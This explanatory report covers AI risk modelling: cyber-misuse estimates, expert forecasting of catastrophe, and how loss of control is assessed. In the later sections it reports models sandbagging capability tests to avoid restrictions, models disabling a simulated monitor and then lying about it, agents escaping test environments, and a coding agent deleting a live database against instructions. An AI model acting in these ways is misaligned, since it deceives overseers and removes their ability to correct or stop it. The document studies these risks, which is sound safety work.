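AI is a further source of dependence between the quantities in a risk model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. The paper finds that most current risk models assume independence anyway. Estimating the relationships quickly becomes more work as quantities are added, because five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related and ten form 45. The tables grow even faster, from 2⁵ = 32 rows for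 a node with five yes-or-no causes to 1,024 rows for one with ten.

Arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop. This makes it awkward to model attackers and defenders who adapt to each other, unless the analyst draws a separate set of nodes for each time period.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

The figure of 5 attempts a year would only be an estimate. Suppose the true number is equally likely to be 3 or 7, and the success rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. The annual harm without AI is then $30 million, $70 million, $90 million or $210 million, each with a probability of 25%. The average is still $100 million, but the harm is below average in three of the four cases and more than twice the average in the fourth.

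Monte Carlo simulation does the same thing when there are too many combinations to list. A computer draws a value for each uncertain quantity from a range, calculates the harm, and repeats this thousands of times to show how widely the results vary. The ranges may come from past data or experts' judgement. Touzet and colleagues caution that the results can be no better than the ranges.

### Defenders and the baseline

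Suppose companies now use AI too, to test their backups, and this cuts the backups' failure rate from 20% to 10%. The attack now succeeds with probability 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.015, and the annual harm is 8,000 × 0.015 × $1 million = $120 million. If companies also halve the attackers' chance of spreading, the harm falls to $60 million. That is less than before anyone had AI, even though the criminals' AI model is just as capable as it was when the harm was $240 million.

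How much of the $120 million is due to AI depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the original $100 million, AI added $20 million. But companies might have improved their backups even without AI. In that case, the harm without AI would have been 5,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $50 million, and AI is responsible for $70 million. Choosing between these baselines means judging what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

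AI developers often compare a new model with the models already on the market. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, warn that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If a new model raises the harm from $240 million to $250 million, its developer can report an increase of $10 million, although AI as a whole now adds $150 million. The developer's comparison suits a decision about one release, because withholding the new model would prevent only the last $10 million. But regulators who want to know whether AI has made crime intolerable need to compare the current harm with the harm there would be without AI.

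This second baseline is getting harder to measure. Workshop participants expected that, as criminals build AI into their ordinary work, data on attacks carried out without it will become scarce. Researchers may then have to run experiments with recruited volunteers to find out how much difference AI makes.

### SaferAI's nine models

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried this kind of modelling with real data. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models built from the same four quantities as the example above: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Each model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The scenarios include amateurs who send phishing emails, gangs that use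 ransomware against small or large firms, saboteurs of infrastructure, and elite state hackers who steal secrets.

To estimate the chance of success, Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that the attack fails if any step fails. They asked for the chance that each step would succeed if the previous one had, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps. When attackers have several techniques for a step, the models use an OR gate if attackers can try them all, and a different rule if they can try only one. In the invented example without AI, attackers who had to choose between phishing and the software flaw would get in at most 25% of the time, instead of 40%.

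The baseline figures came from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, mostly from years when few criminals used AI. To account for AI, Murray and colleagues had to turn benchmark scores into probabilities. They used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each benchmark. They then asked experts how often attackers would get into a small firm's network if their AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts' answers are judgements, because no data directly connect solving these tasks to breaking into a network.

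Nine cybersecurity experts made these judgements for one scenario, ransomware against small firms, each giving about 50 estimates. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play the roles of five experts, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values. Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates into a range of annual losses for each scenario.

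With the best AI systems of October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest relative increase was in amateur phishing. Expected losses were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve the hardest tasks. The quantity that contributed most to the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker.

Murray and colleagues calculated how much each of the four quantities contributed to the increase in the total by comparing logarithms, which suits quantities that are multiplied together. In the invented example, attempts rose by a factor of 1.6 and success by a factor of 1.5, so the total rose by a factor of 2.4. Attempts account for ln 1.6 / ln 2.4 ≈ 54% of the increase, and success accounts for the other 46%.

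The seven increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because Murray and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The large increase for phishing is especially uncertain, since neither benchmark measures the ability to deceive people. In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, expected losses fell. The explanations Claude generated were that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But Claude's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers an average that depends on a few very high values, so at least part of the fall is an artefact of the method.

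In the one scenario that both estimated, the human experts expected much larger increases than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The eight scenarios that relied on Claude may therefore understate the risk.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge several other limits:

- **Defenders don't react.** They left out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. In the invented example, better defences were enough to turn an increase in harm into a decrease.
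- **Every attacker has full access to the AI.** If safeguards kept half of the 1,000 groups from using it, the harm would be $120 million from groups with AI and $50 million from groups without, or $170 million in all.
- **Averages can hide disasters.** A hundred losses of $1 million add up to $100 million, but so do 99 losses of $500,000 and one of $50.5 million.
- **Attacks of a wholly new kind are missing.** A baseline needs past cases, and a new kind of attack has none.

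They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and think the results are more useful for setting priorities. That seems right, but the priorities also call for caution, because the artefact that lowered two totals also distorted how important some steps appeared.

### Estimating damage or watching a threshold

The workshop paper compares SaferAI's scenario-based estimation with the Berkeley proposal to use Bayesian networks for setting thresholds. Researchers from both projects wrote the comparison, so it is well informed but not independent. These labels are a little misleading, because SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks too. The two approaches differ mainly in purpose.

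| | Scenario-based estimation | Bayesian network for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much damage does this kind of attack do, and how much of it is due to AI? | Has the risk reached a level that should trigger action? |
| Needs | A specific attacker, target and method; a baseline; estimates for each step at several levels of AI ability | A map of causes across the whole system, including defences; a probability table for each node; a steady supply of new evidence |
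| Result | A range of annual losses | The probability that the risk is, for example, "high" or "intolerable" |
| Suits | Finding the step where a defence would help most | Deciding when to pause a release or order an audit |

Scenario-based estimates are less suitable for thresholds because they leave out many possible scenarios. Some workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give only a lower bound on the total risk. If the combined risk from nine well-estimated scenarios exceeds a limit, the total risk does too. But a combined risk below the limit doesn't show that a system is safe, because the missing scenarios might make up the difference.

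In the Berkeley paper, Jackson and colleagues argue that a Bayesian network can estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, because it needs information about the conditions for the event rather than a record of past cases. They cite its use for rare ship collisions and for accidents that spread through chemical plants. AI is harder to model because attackers and their tools can change within months, and they accept that there may not be enough data for a complex network. They illustrate the method with phishing but don't propose a definitive threshold. They add that society would still have to decide what level of risk is intolerable, even with a precise estimate.

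Workshop participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. Two models can give different totals but support the same decision. In the invented example, the fault tree gave a success rate of 2% and the network with careless and careful companies gave 4.25%, but halving backup failures would halve the harm in both. Many participants also doubted that more detailed models were worthwhile with such poor data, because each extra step requires another guess.

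### Failures nobody thought of

All of these methods require analysts to say in advance how things could go wrong. Jackson and colleagues think the methods would need considerable changes to suit AI. A general-purpose AI system can encounter situations its developers never imagined, and its errors may look like correct answers. If analysts leave out a branch, the total excludes its risk, however large.

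Defenders of modelling reply that a rough model is useful because it exposes assumptions. Suppose one analyst expects $240 million of harm from AI-assisted ransomware and another expects $120 million. With the tree, they can see that they agree about phishing but disagree about how often backups will fail. They could then investigate backup failures rather than argue from the totals about whether AI is dangerous. Murray and colleagues say one reason to publish figures they don't fully trust is that experts can then say exactly which ones they think are wrong.

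The reply is convincing for choosing defences and deciding what to study next, because those decisions can improve even when the total is wrong. It doesn't help someone who wants to certify that an AI system is safe, because then the missing branches matter most, and a careful discussion of the existing branches may draw attention away from them.

### Testing a risk model

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers can with a model of flood risk, because no such catastrophe has happened and the model is supposed to help prevent the first one. The workshop didn't resolve this problem, but researchers can still test parts of a model.

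Modellers can backtest a model by giving it older data and comparing its predictions with what happened next. The Berkeley paper describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 for a campaign of data theft and ransom demands against 17 organisations in one month. The invented example assumes that each group makes 8 attempts a year with AI. A case like this would be a reason to check whether that number is too low, although one campaign can't establish the average. Backtesting is difficult because reports of damage vary widely between sources and many records omit whether the attackers used AI.

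Experiments can test a single link. Researchers might give an AI model to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers and compare how well the two halves write phishing emails. Suppose AI raised the success rate from 25% to 35%, rather than to 50% as in the example. The chance of getting in would be 0.35 + 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.48, the attack would succeed 2.4% of the time, and the annual harm would be $192 million instead of $240 million. Such trials are expensive, can't include elite state hackers, and measure only the AI systems that exist today.

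Sensitivity analysis shows which input errors would change the estimate most. In the example with AI, raising the success rate of the software flaw from 20% to 30% increases the harm by only 8%, since phishing already gets attackers into many of the same companies. Raising the failure rate of backups from 20% to 30% increases the harm by 50%. Better data on backups would therefore improve the estimate more than better data on software flaws. A model can pass this test and still be wrong, because the test examines how the model responds to its inputs, not whether its structure matches reality.

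To check the structure, the Berkeley paper suggests adapting tests that psychologists use for questionnaires. These would check whether the network matches known sequences of attack, whether it leaves out an important cause, and whether its results rise and fall with those of red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. The paper adds that it isn't enough for experts to look at the model and agree with it.

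Even a risk model that passes will go out of date. Workshop participants wanted its builders to record each assumption with the evidence for it and their confidence in it, so that they know which ones to re-examine when a much more capable AI model comes out or criminals try a new kind of attack. Participants generally thought that such events should prompt an update, and that a fixed schedule alone would not be enough.

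## How can the likelihood of an unprecedented event be estimated?

Analysts need a probability for each step in a risk model, but they cannot look these up for a disaster that has never happened. They can draw on past frequencies, near misses, partial failures and expert judgement. For catastrophes caused by AI, the records of past events and near misses are short, so most published figures come from experts.

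### Past frequencies

Suppose advanced AI systems have been in use for four years without a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* in every year, and the years are independent, the chance of four quiet years is (1 − *p*)⁴. To find an upper bound, statisticians ask how large *p* could be before a record this quiet became surprising, which by convention means a chance below 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.05

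*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%

Four years without the event therefore rule out only yearly probabilities above about 53%. The record is too short to exclude a value of 53%, but this doesn't make that value likely. The upper bound falls slowly as the record gets longer. Thirty years without the event would lower it to 9.5%, and about 3,000 would lower it below one in a thousand.

A short record also provides little evidence for choosing between moderate estimates. Suppose an analyst thinks yearly probabilities of 1% and 10% are equally plausible. The chance of four years without the event is 96% in the first case and 66% in the second. After four such years, by Bayes' theorem, the analyst's confidence in the 1% estimate should rise from 50% to 59%.

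Even these weak conclusions assume that the systems did not change. If developers replaced last year's models with much more capable ones, only the latest year counts, and the bound rises to 95%. The risk may have fallen if safeguards also improved, but the absence of disasters can't show whether it rose or fell.

When an event has no precedent, analysts sometimes estimate its probability from the frequency of a wider class of events. But AI belongs to many classes, which can give very different estimates. The probability seems very low if AI is compared with earlier technologies that people feared would end humanity, since none has done so, but high if it is compared with species that met a more capable competitor, many of which died out. No data can settle which comparison is the better guide.

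### Near misses and partial failures

A precursor is an event that could have led to a disaster but did not. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence of events at Three Mile Island melted part of the core. AI now has precursors too, including the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents attacked real organisations during tests.

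To get a probability from a precursor, analysts multiply how often it happens by the chance that it would have gone all the way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's AI agents get out of their test environments 20 times a year. Automatic monitoring misses 2 of the 20, and in both cases staff shut the agent down by hand. The company can estimate that monitoring fails 10% of the time, but it has seen only two manual shutdowns. By the same formula as before, two successes rule out only failure rates above 78%. So the company runs 100 drills, in which shutdown fails twice. The expected number of escapes that nobody stops is then

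20 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.04 a year

or one every 25 years. This is much more useful than knowing that no such escape has happened yet, and it shows the company which barrier to test next. But the 2% comes from drills, and a real agent might behave in ways the drills left out. An agent that evades monitoring may also be harder to shut down, in which case multiplying the two failure rates gives too low an answer. And an escape that nobody stops is not yet a catastrophe. The company would still have to judge how often one would lead to the other.

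A rising count of precursors is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect more dangerous systems, more use of the same systems or better detection. People also respond to near misses. If the company repairs its test environments after the fifth escape, the earlier frequency no longer applies.

### How experts estimate a probability

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements. Touzet and colleagues recommend it where data are sparse, and advise organisers to use a formal protocol, train the experts and choose a diverse panel.

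The organisers usually start by decomposing the question. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this for the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and do damage on the order of a trillion dollars. Rose Hadshar gives his four steps in an overview of AI forecasts:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems of the relevant kind (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
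3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the deployed systems then seek power with very damaging results (65%).

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they can be multiplied: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 14%. A critic can dispute the 40% without disputing the rest. A weakness of decomposition is that small errors compound along the chain. If Carlsmith had put each step ten percentage points higher, the answer would have been 25%.

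Organisers can also ask forecasters about only the later links. In a pilot study, METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, asked forecasters whether progress would become more than three times as fast if AI matched top human researchers at AI research by 2027. It also asked whether the effects on society would be extreme if progress did speed up that much. People who disagree about when such AI will arrive can still find out whether they agree about what would follow.

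The next step is calibration, in which experts answer questions whose answers the organisers can check, such as how many software flaws a public database listed last year. Suppose an expert gives ten ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and only five contain it. That expert is overconfident and should widen the ranges. In some methods, the organisers also give more weight to experts who do well. Bayesian networks need many expert estimates, and Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated ones among the obstacles to using these networks for AI.

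Experts then write down their own estimates before hearing anyone else's, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. After that, they exchange reasons. In the Delphi method, which a 2026 study used to rank AI risks, they do this over several rounds and usually anonymously. Discussion can correct mistakes, such as missing a safeguard or giving too much weight to a recent and vivid incident. Finally, each expert revises their estimate privately. The aim is to remove disagreement caused by misunderstanding, and experts who still disagree should not have to pretend to agree.

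### Why the pooling rule matters

If the organisers want a single figure, they have to combine the experts' estimates. The rule they choose for combining them can affect that figure more than anything the experts said in discussion, for example when one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 20%.

- The arithmetic mean is (0.1% + 20%) / 2 ≈ 10%.
- The geometric mean is √(0.001 × 0.20) ≈ 1.4%.

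The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one of the two experts is correct but has no idea which. It depends mostly on the higher figure, so if the first expert changed 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean would barely move. The geometric mean treats a tenfold difference the same way anywhere on the scale, and the same change would lower it from 1.4% to 0.14%. If either expert answered zero, the geometric mean would also be zero.

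With more than two experts, organisers often use the median, the middle value. For estimates of 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.5%, the geometric mean is 0.6% and the arithmetic mean is 4.3%. The median would stay at 0.5% even if the most worried expert said 90%. This prevents one extreme estimate from skewing the result, but it also hides that expert's warning, which matters if they know something the others don't. Anyone who publishes a pooled figure should therefore say which method they used and show the individual estimates.

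### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to apply these methods to human extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts in fields such as AI, biological threats and nuclear weapons, or "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions.

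Participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their figures over four stages. The organisers paid prizes for good written reasons. For questions about the years after 2030, they couldn't reward accuracy without waiting decades, so they used "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters earn points for predicting what the other participants will say. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median estimates for AI, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

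| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how dangerous the world is in general rather than about AI.

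### Why the two groups did not converge

Expecting advanced AI to arrive later explains only a small part of why the superforecasters' estimates were lower than the experts'. The tournament's closing survey allows a rough test of this, because it asked how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, this condition raised the superforecasters' median from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high as the superforecasters', compared with nine times without the condition.

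Much of the rest concerned whether even a very capable AI could kill everyone. Hadshar reports that sceptical participants pointed to the difficult logistics, the millions of people who live in remote places, and the likelihood that humans would defend themselves. Worried participants answered that AI might invent new ways to attack and might only have to succeed once.

Four months of argument about these points changed very little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think the participants were partly looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when the questions are so distant that nobody will be embarrassed by being wrong. The researchers note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were.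 This fits the researchers' explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger is decades away.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates, most of them anonymous, and another doubted that comment threads could handle such complicated questions. A third commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were an unusual group to begin with. About 42% had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Their median is therefore not a good guide to what AI researchers as a whole believe.

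A smaller follow-up makes the format seem less important. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to work out why they disagreed. The two sides remained far apart. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which they defined more broadly than extinction, at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap is no surprise, but close discussion in a small group did not remove it. (These are almost the two figures in the pooling example, so a single "expert estimate" from this group could be 10% or under 2%.)

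### Which group was more accurate?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate overall on these questions.

Both superforecasters and experts had expected much slower progress in AI. The check covered their forecasts for three benchmarks and for when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad result alone, superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

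In an earlier experiment with similar results, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and the superforecasters missed by the widest margin. The experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

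The superforecasters' errors about AI progress count against any low estimate of extinction risk that relied on slow progress, but they don't show that the experts are right about extinction. A superforecaster who corrected only that mistake would end up near the 1% from the closing survey, not at the experts' figure. Fast progress on mathematics problems is also weak evidence about whether AI could or would kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risks and found correlations close to zero.

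In the same check, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports pooling. Yet individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This is the problem of the clean record again, because a forecaster who always predicts no disaster will have an excellent score until the first one happens.

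Reciprocal scoring, which rates participants on how well they predict others' answers, hasn't settled the matter either. Participants with the best scores gave lower estimates of AI risk, and among the top fifth of superforecasters the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members had often discussed forecasts together. Their higher scores may therefore reflect familiarity with their colleagues' views rather than skill at predicting events.

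The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel about AI, and its more recent surveys show experts and superforecasters agreeing on some questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the two groups gave nearly identical forecasts in spring 2026 of how much AI will matter by 2040, and that the superforecasters' forecasts had moved further over the previous nine months. In the panel's next survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert.

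The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to step in first. These figures can't be compared directly with the 12% from 2022, because the panel is different and the new questions assume a particular speed of progress.

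### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify such an estimate. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but there is no comparable set of cases for extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, but AI has no comparable theory. The third is personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork that looks more precise than it is.

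They also argue that a good track record doesn't help, because nobody can measure skill at forecasting very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a probability of 0.1%, and another gives each of them 1%. Even if the second forecaster is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the first forecaster gets the better score. Forecasters could overestimate or underestimate the probability of rare events by a factor of ten for years without anyone noticing.

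Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument, about legitimacy, is that a government owes people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and a stranger's hunch is not such a reason. They don't claim that the risk is zero, and they prefer policies that would be worthwhile over a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

The tournament and the public survey that accompanied it give them a good deal of support. In the tournament, well-informed people argued for months and still disagreed widely. In the survey, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that experts and superforecasters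 were probably less susceptible. That is plausible, though an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid acting on some view of the likelihood. Suppose a safety rule would cost $2 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of an AI disaster that does $1 trillion of damage. If that chance is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of ½ × *p* × $1 trillion a year, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 0.4%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if *p* were below 0.4%, whether or not officials say so, and nobody can challenge that assumption unless they do.

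This is a good argument against silence, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable. The 0.4% is calculated from the costs and the damage, so it doesn't show the true value of *p*. The government may also have reasons that don't depend on expected losses, such as doubts about whether the rule would work or who would have to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the whole calculation and still object to using an expert's 3% in it.

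Disputed probability estimates can still inform some decisions. A policymaker can work out the break-even probability, above which a measure is worthwhile, and check whether the disagreement among forecasters would change the decision. If the break-even probability of an AI catastrophe this century is 1%, the measure is worthwhile under both the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% and the experts' estimate of 12%. If it is 5%, the decision depends on which group to believe, and the policymaker needs better evidence or a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities.

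Tournament participants made a similar choice when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks to humanity. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although they disagreed about how probable the risk was. Hadshar suggests that they thought work on AI risk was short of funding. The agreement had limits. When asked in the closing survey how to divide $50 billion in a world that had not yet spent anything on these risks, superforecasters put nuclear risk first.

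Estimates can also show where a disagreement lies. Answers to the conditional questions, for example, showed that timing was only a small part of the disagreement. Neither use requires accurate figures. But justifying a ban by claiming that the risk is exactly 3%, or approving a system because a panel's median is just below a legal limit, would require an accuracy that nobody has demonstrated.

Forecasts of nearer events are easier to defend because people can check them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. Such checks can come quickly. In the spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts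 and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

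## How is the risk of losing control of AI assessed?

Carlsmith's estimate of 14% concerned AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Such power-seeking is one of the scenarios that analysts call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Assessors ask what would have to be true for control to fail, look for smaller failures of the same kind, and sometimes combine the results in a risk model. They first have to decide what counts as losing control, and the main definitions differ.

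### What counts as losing control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda that draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its definition of loss of control covers people passively ceding control as well as AI systems undermining it in pursuit of their own goals. The previous edition, *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), named AGI as an example of the systems concerned. The 2026 definition drops this example, so it no longer suggests that the risk begins only when AI matches people at most cognitive work.

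*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition includes cases where recovery is possible but slow and ruinous, which the previous edition's wording, "no clear path" to regaining control, had left unclear. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plans on the distinction between costly and impossible recovery. It adds that a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction, since people might survive at the margins of a world they no longer ran.

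The EU's Code of Practice defines loss of control much more broadly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that this could describe things that already happen, such as a coding agent wiping a company's live database after someone had told it to change nothing. That agent was unreliable, but people easily regained control, so the case falls outside the international report's definition.

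Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, propose three degrees of loss of control instead of one definition. A deviation causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The line between the first two is $1.4 billion of damage, which is the US government's 2011 threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation.

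Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction. All 12 are far above the $1.4 billion threshold, so none is an example of a deviation.

The chart of these scenarios plots severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) against persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). But Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both, so each scenario has the same score on each axis. The chart therefore can't distinguish a vast power cut that engineers end in a day from a smaller harm that nobody can stop. The three degrees are useful terms, but the chart doesn't provide independent evidence for them.

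### Sudden and gradual loss

Most of these scenarios begin at a particular moment. Chin treats gradual loss of control as a separate catastrophic risk, and Casper and Mindermann describe it as AI systems slowly accumulating economic, cultural and governmental influence.

In a hypothetical case, a finance ministry lets an AI system check its budget, then draft it, and then settle disputes between departments. Each step saves money, and officials can reverse it at the time. Fifteen years later, the system has never disobeyed anyone, but no official knows how to write a budget, and switching the system off would stop pension payments.

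Two of the most detailed assessments set aside gradual loss of control. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on active loss of control and discuss overreliance on AI in another chapter. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method. Neither choice is evidence that gradual loss of control is less likely. Assessing it requires different measurements, because a test for dangerous abilities would not detect a ministry's dependence on an AI system to prepare its budget. An assessor might instead record how often officials overturn the system's proposals and whether they could produce a budget without it.

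*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI system gains it. For example, if faulty trading agents brought down the banks, neither people nor the agents would be in charge of the economy.

### Measuring capability

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control. An AI system must be able to undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and be in an environment where it has the opportunity.

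An AI's relevant abilities include making and carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising tests, evading monitoring, and copying itself to other computers. Testers measure each ability by splitting it into tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute tested self-copying in two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both did well at obtaining computing power but were less consistent at other steps. According to Bengio and colleagues, models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require.

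Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough to cause a loss of control. The length of the tasks that agents can complete is growing quickly. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR added that its tasks could not reliably measure longer time horizons. An AI would still have to work for much longer than 16 hours to sustain a campaign against people trying to stop it, which is also a different kind of task from the software work that METR tested.

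A system would also have to combine several abilities. Suppose a plan has five steps, each requiring a different ability, and an AI system succeeds at each step 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the plan 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. Raising its success rate at each step to 95% raises that to 77%. Separate tests of the five abilities would show moderate progress, even though the chance of completing the whole plan had more than doubled. Casper and Mindermann therefore treat results on self-copying or resistance to shutdown as early evidence about individual abilities, not as evidence that current systems could cause full loss of control.

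A model that fails at a dangerous task in a test may still be capable of it. Casper and Mindermann note that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. Some testers try to find worse behaviour by removing a model's trained refusals, giving it more tools or slightly altering its internal numbers. But in some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when they had information that a high score would lead to restrictions.

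### Measuring propensity

To measure propensity, testers put a system in a situation where undermining control would help it complete a task, and count how often it undermines control. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. Because that instruction comes close to inviting such behavior, the experiment shows what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do this in ordinary use.

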